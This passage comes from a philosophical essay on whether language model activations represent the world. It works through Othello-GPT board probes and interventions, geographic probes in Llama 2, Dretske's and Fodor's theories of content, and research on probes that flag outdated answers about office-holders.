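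Li and colleagues then changed the activations. Suppose the probe reads the board as B, and B′ is the same board with one disc altered. Write x for the activations, p(x) for the probe's reading and L for the distance between that reading and B′. The team repeatedly applied the step

x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

where α is a small number, which moves the activations towards a state that the probe reads as B′. Changing one layer was not enough, because later layers also drew on unaltered activations and partly restored the old disc. The team therefore repeated the change at each of the following layers.

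If the network used this information, its predicted moves should now fit B′. In 1,000 test cases, the predictions without any intervention averaged 2.68 errors against the legal moves in B′, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves omitted. The intervention reduced the average to 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, B′ was a position that no sequence of legal moves can produce, and the network had never received a game leading to it. The intervention still reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

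### Mine, yours and later tests

Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg examined the same network in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) and found that a linear probe can classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty", although it fails with black, white and empty. Othello-GPT predicts the moves of both players, so at each turn it matters whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Moving the activations for a square from "yours" to "mine" also changed the predicted moves to fit the altered board.

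In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the possibility that the contents of a network's states don't match human concepts, because its training was so unlike human learning. "Mine" and "yours" are familiar concepts, but they differ from the ones the first team had looked for.

Later work has mostly supported the finding. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises it as a two-step procedure in which the network updates its representation of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. Linear representations of the board appear even in single-layer networks, though they are stronger in deeper ones. Other researchers retrained larger language models on Othello, including versions of T5, Llama 2 and Mistral, and found the layout of the board in them too. *What if Othello-Playing Language Models Could See?* (2025) added pictures of the board to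 the lists of moves, which improved the predictions and made the internal representations more robust. This result concerns how efficiently a model learns and does not settle whether a model trained on moves alone can represent a board.

### A board computed now and a city learned earlier

Othello-GPT's weights have not changed since its training ended, but if two people start a new game and type in their moves, its activations will change with every move. The weights contain a procedure for working out the board position from the moves the players supply. The model's state therefore tracks the game as it is played, but only through the typed moves. If someone knocks the discs out of place, the state will still match the typed record.

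In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran 39,585 place names through Meta's Llama 2 language models and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the activations at the end of each name. With the largest model, the probes accounted for about 91% of the variation in location among places the probes had not been trained on.

The probe learned from true coordinates, so it could learn where each country lies and do well even if the network encoded only which country a place is in. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore withheld one whole country at a time. They measured error as the fraction of other predictions that fell nearer to a place's true location than its own prediction did, so guessing would score 0.5. The average error for the largest model rose from 0.071 to 0.164, still far better than guessing. The probe tended to put a withheld country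 in the right direction from the others but not in the right spot, which Gurnee and Tegmark call weak evidence that the network itself represents the geography.

The results for places within New York City were much poorer. The best probe accounted for about 36% of the variation, and predictions for a withheld borough were only slightly better than chance. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-analysed these scores and found that they could come from either a map of the city or clues in the wording of the names. A library's name might include "Queens", for example, which reveals its borough. So Llama 2 may have something like a rough map of the world without having a detailed map of the city.

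It is less certain that the model uses the map than that Othello-GPT uses its board. Gurnee and Tegmark found individual units that respond to location and others that respond to dates, but their clearest intervention was on a date unit. When they fixed that unit at different values, the model changed its prediction of the decade in which a famous song, film or book was written.

A network's weights must link the name Kiruna to a location, because the location can't be computed from the letters of the name. The network learned this link from its training text. The centre of Kiruna, in northern Sweden, is moving about three kilometres east because of an iron mine, and a frozen model will go on computing the old location. None of these probes is accurate enough to detect the difference. The activations for a name do vary with the surrounding text, and putting ten random tokens before a name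 made its location harder to read, but those tokens contained no information about the place.

The weights supply the fact itself for Kiruna, but for Othello they supply a procedure for working facts out. Both the fact and the procedure can go out of date. If players adopted a new rule for trapping discs, Othello-GPT would still compute positions by the old one.

### The board or strings of moves

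The 20 million random games were played without a physical board. The moves and rules completely determine the abstract position in each game, so it is fair to ask whether the network's state is about a board or only about strings of moves.

The sceptic holds that Othello-GPT sorts sequences of moves into equivalence classes, and that "position" is our name for those classes. Two sequences m and n are equivalent when, for every continuation c, mc is legal if and only if nc is legal. Sequences that lead to the same position with the same player to move are always equivalent. A device that sorted sequences into these classes would therefore predict legal moves perfectly, and its task could be fully described without mentioning discs.

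But positions and classes don't match exactly. No continuation is legal after the last move of a game, so all finished games are equivalent, although their final boards differ. Even before the end, the colour of some discs stops affecting any further move. If the network tracked those discs as accurately as the rest, that would be evidence that it represents the board rather than only the class. Li and colleagues found that their probes read a square most accurately when it had been in its current state for some time, but not for too long, so the network may lose information about old discs. However, they grouped the squares by age, not by whether their colour still mattered, so this result doesn't settle the question.

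The impossible positions are better evidence. No legal moves lead to them, so after an intervention that produces one, the network's state can't represent the moves that led there. The sceptic can still say that the state represents which moves would be acceptable next. According to Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, Ruyant argued similarly in 2026 that language models in general represent a class of appropriate linguistic production and not the world. Fintan Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, starts from the weaker assumption that networks can come to represent their training data "or more general features of that data". A position in Othello could be one of these features.

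Ruyant's view has to account for how Othello-GPT's internal state is organised. A state that only listed acceptable moves would need one entry per move. The network instead has directions for the individual squares, and altering one disc in this internal state changes the predicted moves in the way the rules require. Li and colleagues also measured how strongly each disc affected a predicted move. In the version trained on random games, the discs that mattered were almost exactly the ones that made the move legal. A defender of Ruyant can answer that representing the board is still only a step in predicting text. This is hard to refute in Othello because the moves determine the board, so the board can't vary independently of them.

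In ordinary language, what people write can differ from what is true. Many people have written that Napoleon was unusually short, although he was about average height for his time. Suppose a state in a pretrained network leads it to continue a sentence about him with "short". If the state represents what people would appropriately write, it may be correct, but if it represents Napoleon's height, it is wrong. Probing can't show which standard applies, because both are compatible with the same activations.

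### Why a matching structure is not enough

The network's state matches the board in structure, as a street map matches its streets, but this does not settle the matter, because structural likeness is too easy to find. The mathematician Max Newman made this objection in 1928 to Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world.

Take any 64 tins from a kitchen cupboard. Assign each tin to a different square of the board by whatever method you like, and call two tins "neighbours" when their squares touch. The tins under this relation now have exactly the structure of the board. In general, let R be a relation on a set D, and let f pair each member of D with a different member of another set of the same size. The relation

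R′ = {(f(x), f(y)) : (x, y) ∈ R}

then gives the second set the same structure as the first. So the claim that some relation among the tins matches the board tells us only that there are enough tins. If structure alone determined content, the cupboard would represent the Othello board, along with everything else that has 64 parts.

One can reply that the relation must be specified in advance, for example as the distance between two vectors, so that a match would be a real discovery. This excludes the tins, but not every such case. Li and colleagues drew the geometry of their probes and saw a jumbled version of the board's grid even for an untrained network, which could not predict legal moves.

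Nicholas Shea sets a stricter requirement, that the system exploit the match. Its internal processing must be sensitive to the relation in question, and this sensitivity must help explain how the system succeeds at its task. Nothing in the kitchen depends on which tins are "neighbours". Rats, by contrast, have place cells, neurons that fire at particular locations, and the connections between these cells match the layout of a place. If a rat's brain uses those connections to plan a route, the rat gets to its food because they match.

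Shea also requires that information be used before it counts as representation, as when a firefighter uses smoke to find a fire. Almost every effect carries some information about its causes, so without this requirement nearly everything would represent something. In Othello-GPT, the interventions are evidence that the network uses the information about the board. There is less evidence of this kind for the coordinates in Llama 2.

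### Learning history as a second condition

Exploitation alone does not solve the problem of error. Coelho Mollo and Millière address it with the second of their two conditions, a history of selection. The first condition, a causal-informational relation to the world, is easier to meet, because patterns in text depend on what people have seen, measured or heard about. Even Othello-GPT's random games had a cause of this kind. The program that generated them had to track each position to choose a legal move, so the computer's memory states shaped every record.

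The history of selection is the harder condition to meet, because next-token prediction seems to select only for predicting tokens well. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, which is to predict tokens, from an ultimate function that it serves by predicting them, such as giving true answers. Their first draft in 2023 relied mainly on post-training that uses people's rankings of answers. The published article relies more on fine-tuning in general, including any post-training towards norms such as factual accuracy, and adds a more tentative argument based on prediction alone.

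Coelho Mollo and Millière illustrate fine-tuning by imagining judges who compare pairs of answers by accuracy alone. Patterns of activation that carry information about the subject survive the training because they help the model answer accurately. They thereby acquire the function of carrying that information, and when they fail to do so, the model misrepresents. The patterns do not have to be right very often to have this function. Frightened animals give many false alarms, but a state that natural selection favoured for detecting predators still represents a predator when there isn't one. However, having such a function does not give a model a way to correct new errors while in use, which Reynolds treats as a separate achievement.

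Proponents of the argument from prediction alone note that there are far more ways of describing situations than there are situations. A network could memorise the descriptions, but it would need fewer resources to encode each situation once and derive suitable continuations from it. Training therefore tends to favour states that encode the situation. Othello is their best example, because different sequences of moves can lead to the same position and the rules define exactly which moves are legal. They expect the same in ordinary language only in limited domains, since conversation has few such rules.

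Their account has the odd consequence that CLIP, a model that receives pictures, is a poor candidate for referential grounding, while a chatbot trained on text and then fine-tuned for accuracy is a good one. Like some similar models, CLIP learns only to match images with captions, so its training gives it no function that involves anything beyond the match.

The argument about Othello seems right about how the board state arose. Training kept the activations that carried the position because they led to legal moves. But those activations can equally be described as carrying a class of equivalent sequences, and selection can't favour one of two things that always occur together. The frog example raised the same problem with food and small dark things. The interventions give some reason to prefer the board, because describing the state square by square lets a researcher predict what the network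 will do when she alters it. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a good theory of content for networks should make such predictions possible.

### Positions that nobody had reached

A theory that appeals to history must also explain how a state can represent something that never occurred in that history. Othello has so many possible games that most middle-game positions in a new game won't be in the training data. Selection can't have favoured the state for such a position, because that state never occurred during training.

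Ruth Millikan solved the equivalent problem for animals with what she called relational functions. In her example, the mechanism that changes a chameleon's colour has the function of making its skin match whatever it is sitting on. If a chameleon sits on a patterned cloth that none of its ancestors ever met, its skin is supposed to match that cloth. Selection favoured the mechanism for matching skin to surroundings in general, and the particular surface determines how the skin should look. Similarly, selection favoured a rule that relates honeybee dances to the location of nectar, so a dance that no bee has performed before can still point to a particular meadow, correctly or incorrectly.

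In the same way, training favoured a procedure in Othello-GPT that relates any sequence of moves to the position it leads to. Given a new sequence, the network is supposed to produce the state for that position, and producing a different one is a mistake, even if neither state occurred in training. On this account, when experimenters alter a disc in the network's internal state, the network misrepresents the game, and its predicted moves fit the board it represents rather than the one the recorded moves produce.

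Relational functions explain less in the case of Kiruna, because no rule derives a town's coordinates from its name in the way that the rules of Othello derive a board position from the moves. If a network has the function of placing Kiruna in northern Sweden, that function must come from training text about Kiruna or about places the text connects with it. The weights hold no location for a town founded and named after the training cutoff, and no general procedure can derive one from its name.

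### Prediction, feedback or the job in use

People who agree that functions determine content still disagree about where a network's functions come from. Cojocariu objects that function-based theories became credible by explaining animals without language, whose states natural selection shaped through tasks such as feeding and fleeing. Training instead selects a language model's states for linguistic adequacy. When feedback rewards accuracy, the connection to the world belongs to the human raters, and the model has it only through them. Cojocariu concludes that no test conducted in language can distinguish real grounding from sufficiently powerful linguistic mastery.

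Depending on a rater doesn't by itself prevent a state from acquiring a function. A detection dog also depends on its trainer, who decides which sits to reward, yet its sitting indicates explosives. But the dog smells the explosives itself. Cojocariu finds this "proximal coupling" missing in language models, which have only text to go on.

Relying on raters also creates a problem for the argument from fine-tuning. If the raters believe that Napoleon was short, training will favour states that carry information about what the raters believe. Raters can reduce the problem by checking answers against good sources, and automatic checks, such as running a program to see whether it works, also help. The objection doesn't affect Othello-GPT, which had no raters. Cojocariu's doubts about tests in language also don't apply straightforwardly to interventions, which alter a network's activations directly,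 though researchers still read the effect from its output.

The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod looks to the history of the language instead of the history of the model. As Reynolds reports, Grindrod argues that linguistic practice can give a model's words meaning even if its internal states lack the kind of content that mental states have. He draws on Millikan's idea that words survive because they are useful to both speaker and hearer. On this approach, "C5" in Othello-GPT's output can stand for a square because players use it that way, whatever the activations represent. This account of the output is plausible and fits well with the causal-historical account of "Peano", but it leaves open what the activations are about.

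*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a proposal for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, explains functions by a system's present role instead of its past. An AI system has a "deployment function" to do something if people design, deploy or use it to do that. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if it was trained only to predict tokens. A component of the system has the function of doing whatever it does that contributes to that job.

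On this proposal, a state inside a chatbot could have the function of carrying information about a town even if no engineer thought of it. This is meant to answer the obvious worry that engineers don't know what a network's components do, and so can't intend them to do it. The analogy is with ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans knew nothing about these structures, but they wanted the concrete to last in the sea, and the minerals had the function of forming the plates because that was how they helped it last.

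Deployment functions allow for error just as training functions do, since a component that fails to make its contribution has malfunctioned. They are also more practical, because researchers who look inside a network usually want to predict how it will fail at its present task, which may differ from the one it was trained on. The two kinds of function differ most clearly in an imaginary network whose weights match Othello-GPT's by accident. This network represents nothing if states get their functions from training, but if they get them from use, it could begin to represent positions as soon as a club started using it to catch illegal moves.

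But deployment functions depend partly on what users want, so the proposal makes content depend on people in a way that Harnad wanted to avoid. The dependence is milder than in ordinary interpretation, because users determine only the network's job, and researchers can be wrong about how a component contributes to it. Othello-GPT itself is an awkward case, because its makers built it to study, not to referee games. The content of a state can also change when nothing in the network has changed. In the club, a state that failed to match the discs on the table would be wrong. If a programmer used the same network to generate move lists for testing software, there would be no table for the state to match.

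A frozen model's age matters differently on these accounts. If its functions come from training, or from a period of learning as Dretske once proposed, they were complete when the weights were last updated. Functions that come from deployment can change afterwards. A historian might run a 2026 model in 2040 to find out how people wrote about politics in 2026. She needs an answer that names the ministers of 2026, but the same answer would be a mistake in a chatbot that people consult about the current government.

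## The office-holder replaced after training

Tom Wolf was governor of Pennsylvania until January 2023, when Josh Shapiro succeeded him. The training text of Meta's Llama 2 ended in September 2022. When Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, asked the model who governs Pennsylvania in 2024, it named Wolf. That answer is false. The internal state that produced it is harder to judge. If the state represents Wolf as governor in 2024, it is also false. But it may represent him as governor in September 2022, in which case it is true and the only mistake was using it to answer a question about 2024.

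When people's information is out of date, we almost always say they have a false belief about the present rather than a true belief about the past. George III died in January 1820, and the news took months to reach Sydney by ship. In March the colonists there still believed he was king, and they were wrong. We would not say they had a true belief about January, because they treated it as a belief about the present, for example by holding courts in his name.

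A language model provides less behavioural evidence, so our conclusions about what it refers to depend more on the theory of content. The case is most awkward for informational theories, because Shapiro's taking office changed the relation between Llama 2's state and the world without changing anything inside Llama 2.

### Dretske's definition of information

Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, defines information by means of probability. A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

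P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1

where k is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if, given the reading, the probability of there being petrol is 1. The k matters because the same signal can be worth more to someone who knows more. If you learn that your opponent's knight is not on a certain square, and you know that only one other square was open to it, you have also learned where it is.

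Dretske defends the strict requirement of a probability of 1 in several ways. If a bag holds 94 red balls and 6 white ones, you can't know that the ball in your closed hand is red merely because the odds are good. With a lower threshold, a signal could carry each of two pieces of information without carrying both together. Information could also be lost through repeated copying, even if each copy met the threshold. If an article has a 91% chance of matching an official record, and a summary has a 91% chance of matching the article, the summary may match the record only about 83% of the time, which falls short of a 90% threshold that each step met. Facts about governors reach a language model through long chains of this kind.

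On this definition, false information is not information. The definition also implies that no real instrument would carry information if every conceivable fault counted as a possibility, since a voltmeter's spring, for example, might always weaken. Dretske therefore treats some circumstances as fixed and calls them channel conditions. He admits that choosing which ones to fix is partly pragmatic.

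In 2024 Llama 2's state can't carry the information that Wolf is governor, because he isn't. At most it carries the information that he was governor at the cutoff, provided that we count accurate newspapers and successful training among the channel conditions. More surprisingly, correct answers have the same problem. If someone had run the finished model in December 2022, when Wolf was still in office, its state still wouldn't have carried the information that he was governor. He could have resigned in October without affecting the model, so the probability that he was governor, given the model's state, was below 1. One could avoid this result by treating the absence of change as a channel condition. That is reasonable for the capital of France over a year or two, but not for a governorship with an election in November.

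So the bare definition favours describing the state as true about the cutoff, but only because it makes falsehood impossible. A state that can't be false isn't yet a belief or anything like one. Dretske says this too, and gives a separate account of how false beliefs arise.

### A learning period that really ends

The separate account distinguishes the information that a type of state developed to carry from the information it carries on a particular occasion. A teacher shows a child birds and other things and corrects her mistakes until a type of state in her head responds consistently to the information that a thing is a bird. If she later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the same type of state has occurred without carrying that information. Error is possible by then because the learning period has fixed the state's content, so she has falsely represented the aeroplane as a bird.

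Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, called this move ingenious but hopeless. He objected that learning has no definite end, so there is no principled way to say when a child stops learning how to use a word and starts being able to use it wrongly. This objection has little force against a frozen model, because its weights have a last update, and the company that trained it could look up the date.

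Fodor's main objection, as he saw it, concerned what would have happened if an aeroplane had flown over during the child's lessons. Presumably she would have called it a bird too. If we count what would have happened as well as what did, her training linked the state to things that are either birds or aeroplanes, and her later response to an aeroplane is correct. This is the same problem as the frog's with the fly and the bee, and it is still known by Fodor's name for it, the disjunction problem. Dretske could reply that the teacher would have corrected her. But then the state's content depends on what the teacher intended her to learn, so the explanation relies on the content of the teacher's intentions, when it was supposed to explain content without assuming any.

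Pretraining does better here than a classroom. If Shapiro had taken office before the cutoff, news reports would have contained his name where the network predicted Wolf's, and the algorithm would have adjusted the weights. Nobody has to intend anything about governors for this to happen. The adjustment is towards what people wrote, so the doubt about Napoleon's height remains, but newspapers seldom get a governor's name wrong.

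In training text from 2013 the governor of Pennsylvania is Tom Corbett, and in text from 2016 it is Wolf. To predict both, a network has to connect the name with the date that the surrounding text suggests, so training developed the state to carry that connection. Elbadry and colleagues found evidence that models make this connection. They took pairs of questions that differed only in the year and had different correct answers, and copied activations at the position of the year from one run into the other. This restored the first run's answer when done in the early layers, but had almost no effect in the late layers because the information about the year had already moved to other positions in the text.

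If training favoured states that relate an office to its holder at the time in question, then a state that represents Wolf as the holder in 2024 is false. Dretske's account of the learning period therefore supports the description of the model as wrong about today, or at least about the year in the question. The account would not support that description if training had merely linked "Pennsylvania" with "Wolf" regardless of date.

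Another form of Fodor's objection supports the opposite description. He observes that causal theories tend to assign a state whatever content it correlates with best. A frozen model's state will always correlate very well with who governed in September 2022, while its correlation with who governs now gets worse. By this principle, the state represents the governor at the cutoff and can never go out of date. But the principle would also make the colonists' belief in March 1820 true, because that belief correlated best with who had been king when the last ship left England. This is a good reason to reject the principle.

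### Fodor's alternative

Fodor later proposed a theory that needs no learning period. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* sets it out in three clauses. A mental symbol "X" means X if:

1. it is a law that Xs cause "X"s;
2. whenever something other than an X causes an "X", it does so only because Xs do, and the dependence does not also run the other way;
3. this dependence holds at a single time and is not merely a matter of which link came first.

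The first two clauses generalise his proposal about the frog, whose state means fly because bees trigger it only because flies do. The third clause deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell made them salivate only because food had done so first, yet nobody wants to say that salivation means food.

That clause causes a problem in the governor example. A user's question produces the "Wolf" state in Llama 2 because Wolf's time as governor led people to write about him. This dependence is in the past, like the bell's dependence on the food. If every link between governors and newspapers broke tomorrow, the frozen weights would respond to the question exactly as before. So the theory excludes the history that explains the outdated answer.

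A defender of the theory can look for a causal link in the present. If a user pastes in a report that Governor Wolf has just signed a bill, the model will presumably enter a similar state, so Wolf's governing can still cause that state through typed text. For the theory to apply, the model's response to the bare question would have to depend, now, on its response to such reports. That dependence may exist, but frozen weights don't guarantee it.

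Even then, the model's internal state might be about the reports and not about Wolf. Wolf is linked to the state only through the reports, so that link would break if the reports stopped producing the state. But the reports would still produce the state if their own link to Wolf were broken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same difficulty for vision, where an image on the retina stands between a dog and the thought of a dog. A dog can also be heard, so the connection doesn't have to depend on one kind of signal, although the entry expresses doubt that this rescues the theory. A text-only model, by contrast, is connected to governors only through text.

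Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa raise another objection to the second clause. A drug or an electrode could produce the brain state that means dog, whether or not dogs ever produce it. This is mostly a thought experiment for brains, but researchers routinely set a network's activations directly, as they did with Othello-GPT.

*Naturalizing Semantics*, a critique of both philosophers, concludes that neither explains error as he hoped to. Dretske's appeal to the past is still the more promising of the two approaches to the outdated governor, because the model's connection with Wolf lies in the past.

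### How much frozen weights can carry about a later world

Dretske's requirement of certainty obscures a gradual decline that matters in practice. A model's answers about governors are almost as good in the month after the cutoff as on the day itself, but they are nearly worthless twenty years later. Information theory can measure this decline using mutual information, I(A; B), which is the average amount by which learning either A or B reduces uncertainty about the other. One bit is the amount needed to settle a question with two equally likely answers.

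Write W₀ for the world up to the cutoff, W_t for the world t years later, and Θ for the weights. Events after the cutoff did not affect the weights. So for anyone who already knew all of W₀, the weights would add nothing about W_t, which means that I(W_t; Θ | W₀) = 0. Now take the information that W₀ and Θ together carry about W_t. It can be split up in two ways:

I(W_t; W₀, Θ) = I(W_t; W₀) + I(W_t; Θ | W₀)

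I(W_t; W₀, Θ) = I(W_t; Θ) + I(W_t; W₀ | Θ)

In the first line the last term is zero. In the second line the last term can't be negative. Therefore

I(W_t; Θ) ≤ I(W_t; W₀)

Processing a signal can't add information about its source (the data-processing inequality), so frozen weights can't carry more information about a later world than the earlier world did. A bigger network or a better training method can bring the weights closer to this limit but can't raise it.

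Suppose that a country has two parties, each equally likely to be in power at the cutoff, and that every year there is a 10% chance that power passes to the other one. After t years the chance that a different party governs is q = (1 − 0.8^t)/2. The limit, in bits, is

1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

| Years since the cutoff | Chance that the party in power at the cutoff governs | Most that the weights can carry about who governs |
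|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 bit |
| 1 | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 3 | 76% | 0.20 bits |
| 5 | 66% | 0.08 bits |

After one year the model's answer is still right nine times out of ten, but it has lost almost half its information about which party is in power. After five years it is right about two times in three, while random guessing would be right half the time. Some of those correct answers are right only by luck, because the party lost power and then won it back.

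Unlike the gradual decline, the loss of tracking is sudden. After the cutoff, a change of governor no longer changes the weights. The weights still carry information about later governors only because the earlier world makes some later governors more likely than others. Dretske makes the same point about a barometer, which responds to present atmospheric conditions and carries information about tomorrow's weather only because that weather also depends on those conditions.

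These figures do not measure content either. Dretske warns that one can average the amount of information in many messages but not their content. There is no average, for example, of news of a grandmother's stroke and news of a daughter's wedding. If content shrank with the values in the third column, Llama 2's state would be only slightly about the governorship after five years, although the model would still answer the same question with the same name. It is more natural to say that the state has kept its content but become poor evidence of who is governor.

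*Mind the Gap* (2021) tested models on text written after their training period and found that their predictions got worse the later the text was. A larger model alone didn't solve the problem, but continual updating reduced it. In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021), Dhingra, Cole and colleagues trained a model on news from 2010 to 2018 and gave it sentences to complete, such as one about which club Cristiano Ronaldo plays for. It scored 28.1 out of 100 for those years and 19.8 for 2019 and 2020. Attaching the year to each piece of training text raised the scores to 29.6 and 22.2. Updating is also difficult, and *RAG or Learning?* (2026) found that most current methods still struggle when facts keep changing.

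W₀ in the inequality is the whole earlier world, not just the governor's name. In September 2022 it was public knowledge that Pennsylvania's constitution barred Wolf from a third consecutive term and that Shapiro was one of the two main candidates to succeed him. Llama 2's training text could therefore have supported a better answer about 2024 than the model gave.

### Looking for outdated facts in the activations

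Elbadry and colleagues report, as their main result, that a probe can detect from a model's activations whether the fact in question has changed since training. This looks puzzling given the inequality.

They collected 1,342 facts from Wikidata, a public database, about who heads a government, coaches a team, chairs an organisation or owns something. Wikidata gives each holder's start and end dates. The team used these facts to write 3,511 questions about particular years between 2010 and 2026, and put them to six models with cutoffs from September 2022 to June 2024. The models are small by 2026 standards, with between 2 and 9 billion parameters. The team counted a question as changed if the right person for that year had taken office after the model's cutoff.

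For each model, the team trained a linear probe on the activations at the first word of the answer. They tested it only on questions about years after the cutoff, using facts that were not in the probe's training set. They measured how often the probe scored a random changed case above a random unchanged one, which would be 0.5 for guessing. The six probes achieved between 0.83 and 0.95.

Existing methods for catching bad answers, which either measure a model's uncertainty or use probes trained to detect falsehood, did much worse than the probes for changed facts, with average scores between 0.49 and 0.57. The direction in the activations that marked changed facts was nearly at right angles to the directions for correctness and uncertainty, and removing those two directions barely affected the probes for changed facts.

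The team also sorted wrong answers by their origin. When asked who coaches Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, Llama 2 named Thomas Tuchel, a former coach of the club. When asked about the Croatian club NK Lokomotiva, it named Slaven Bilić, who is not in the club's recorded list of coaches. The team calls the first kind of error stale recall and the second confabulation. Both look to a reader like a confident wrong name, but a separate probe distinguished them with scores from 0.89 to above 0.99. The probe's result for Qwen 2.5 is uncertain because that model produced only 18 cases of stale recall.

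The label "stale recall" is a little misleading, because Tuchel had left Paris before Llama 2's cutoff and his name was already wrong when training ended. Wolf, who was still in office at the cutoff, belongs to a category the team calls "obsolete-current". That category fits the ordinary sense of a stale answer, but the probe for telling recall from invention was not trained on it. The result still bears on reference, because answers that draw on a real former coach and answers that match no coach on record differ inside the network, although the training standard was the same for both.

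The same distinction explains why confidence is a poor guide to staleness. On average, the models were least uncertain about correct answers, more uncertain about stale recall and most uncertain about confabulation. But the ranges overlapped so much that a cutoff on uncertainty let through 55% of stale recalls, and the models gave 31% of them with more confidence than a typical correct answer.

### How activations can reveal changes the model never met

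If Llama 2's stated cutoff of September 2022 is accurate and post-training added no later text, events after that date could not have affected its weights. Yet the probe separates facts that changed after the cutoff from facts that did not. By the data-processing inequality, it must rely on information that was available by the cutoff, or that is in the question, and that predicts a later change.

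Insurers routinely rank customers by their chance of dying in the next year without hearing which of them die. If the ranking is good, most of those who die will be near the top. The probe's score measures ranking in the same way.

The kind of office is an obvious cue to whether its holder has changed. Suppose half the questions are about football coaches, 80% of whom have changed, and half are about company owners, 20% of whom have changed. A probe that detected only whether a question was about a coach would score 0.80. Real offices offer finer cues, such as a term limit, an approaching election or a club that dismisses its coach every season. Dhingra and colleagues found signs that models pick up such regularities. When the researchers asked about years further into the future, the models' uncertainty grew fastest for facts that change often. The newer probes could be detecting a sensitivity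 to how often an office changes hands. They can't be detecting plain uncertainty, since it did no better than chance at identifying changed facts.

The year in the question is another, less interesting cue. A probe that compared the year with the cutoff would do well on Elbadry and colleagues' full set of questions, so they tested only on years after the cutoff. This lowered the scores by 0.07 on average, but a later year still makes a change more likely. If a coach took over in 2025, for example, a question about 2024 counts as unchanged and one about 2026 counts as changed. The probe scored highest on Llama 2, which has the earliest cutoff and so the widest spread of later years, though Llama 2 also supplied the most examples of changed facts.

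Two of the team's further tests address these doubts. In one, they examined answers that named a former holder even though nothing had changed since the cutoff. For example, Llama 2 named Toshiba as the owner of the computer maker Dynabook in 2020, after Sharp had bought it. The probes scored such answers low and stale recall high, so they were not simply responding to the names of former holders.

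The more ambitious test gave pairs of models identical prompts about facts that had changed between the earlier model's cutoff and the later one's. Each model's own probe then scored its activations. In all twelve pairs, the probability that the earlier model scored higher was between 0.975 and 0.998. Since the prompts were the same, the team concludes that the probes detect what each model has stored rather than some feature of the question.

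But the probes differed, because the team trained each one on labels that depended on its own model's cutoff. For a coach appointed in 2023, the label for a question about 2025 was "changed" for Llama 2 and "unchanged" for Qwen 2.5. Two probes that detected only the office and the year could learn from such labels to disagree in the way the team observed. The team set aside a fifth of the data for testing, about 700 questions, but one of the comparisons used 985, so it can't have been limited to facts that were new to the probes.

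A better control would be to train a probe on the later model's activations with the earlier model's labels. If it did equally well, the signal would have little to do with what the earlier model had or hadn't learned. Another good test would be to match each office-holder who died unexpectedly after the cutoff with a similar one who survived. If the cutoff is accurate, no probe should be able to tell the two groups apart.

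### Whether a model uses the signal

To find out whether the models use this information, Elbadry and colleagues removed the direction in the activations that separates stale recall from correct answers about heads of government. In Llama 2, none of 300 answers changed. In three other models, between 4% and 9% changed. Removing one direction may leave the same information in others, so this doesn't prove that the models ignore it, but it does make it unlikely that this signal has much influence on their answers in normal operation.

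Pushing the activations strongly along the same direction had a clearer effect. In all five models tested, the name the model had given became less likely and the current holder's score rose, though only very slightly in Llama 2. Many people who took office after training were already known before it, which may explain how the push could favour them. Shapiro, for instance, was already Pennsylvania's attorney general.

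The push had similar effects on correct answers and on invented ones. The team therefore concludes that the direction reflects "holder competition", the extent to which other names were active while the model was settling on one, rather than staleness itself. This fits the insurer's explanation well. If an office has changed hands often, the training text contains many holders' names, which compete when someone asks about the office, and the office is likely to change hands again.

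So there is little reason to think that these models represent their own answers as out of date. A researcher can extract the information, but a state that the network doesn't use hardly counts as a representation. This may not matter to a company that runs a chatbot. A probe that ranks answers by their risk of being outdated is useful whatever it responds to, since software could look up the riskiest ones.

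### Why a stale answer presupposes content

Calling an answer outdated presupposes that it has content, so outdated answers don't show that a language model's words have no connection with the world, as sceptics sometimes suggest. Llama 2's answer is stale because it was correct in September 2022 and is incorrect now, and only something with content can be correct or incorrect. The ants' trail at the picnic can't go out of date, because it was never about Peano. The milder description of the case, that the model's state is true about the cutoff, doesn't help the sceptic, because such a state has content too.

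The stale answer shows that the model had stopped tracking who governs Pennsylvania. This would have been true even if Wolf had stayed in office.

Doctors have long used the question "Who is the president?" as a quick check on memory. A man who can no longer form new memories may name a president who left office years ago. The doctor infers that he has lost track of events since his illness. She still treats his word "president" as meaningful, since otherwise she would have no reason to mark the answer wrong.

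The sceptic's best reply is that a printed railway timetable also goes out of date, though it has content only because people gave it some. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such content derived and gives the percent sign as an example, in contrast with the content of thoughts, which doesn't seem to depend on any convention. On this view, Llama 2's answer is out of date because its reader takes it as a claim about Pennsylvania, whether or not the states inside the network are about anything.

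This reply is correct that staleness doesn't prove that a model's own states have content. But anyone who makes it has given up the original argument, because they grant that the answer is about Pennsylvania and dispute only where its content comes from. The answer's age can't settle that dispute, since the timetable and the colonists' belief about their king both went out of date, although only the timetable's content was derived. Updating the answer wouldn't settle it either, because a timetable that the railway reprinted every night would still get its content from people.

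## The current year in a model without a clock

When someone asks a chatbot such as Llama 2 who governs Pennsylvania and doesn't mention a year, the present tense of "governs" means they are asking about the present. Whether the answer is right therefore depends on which time counts as the present for a model trained in one year and used in another. The model also writes "now" and "this year", and it is not obvious which times these words refer to, because the model has no clock.

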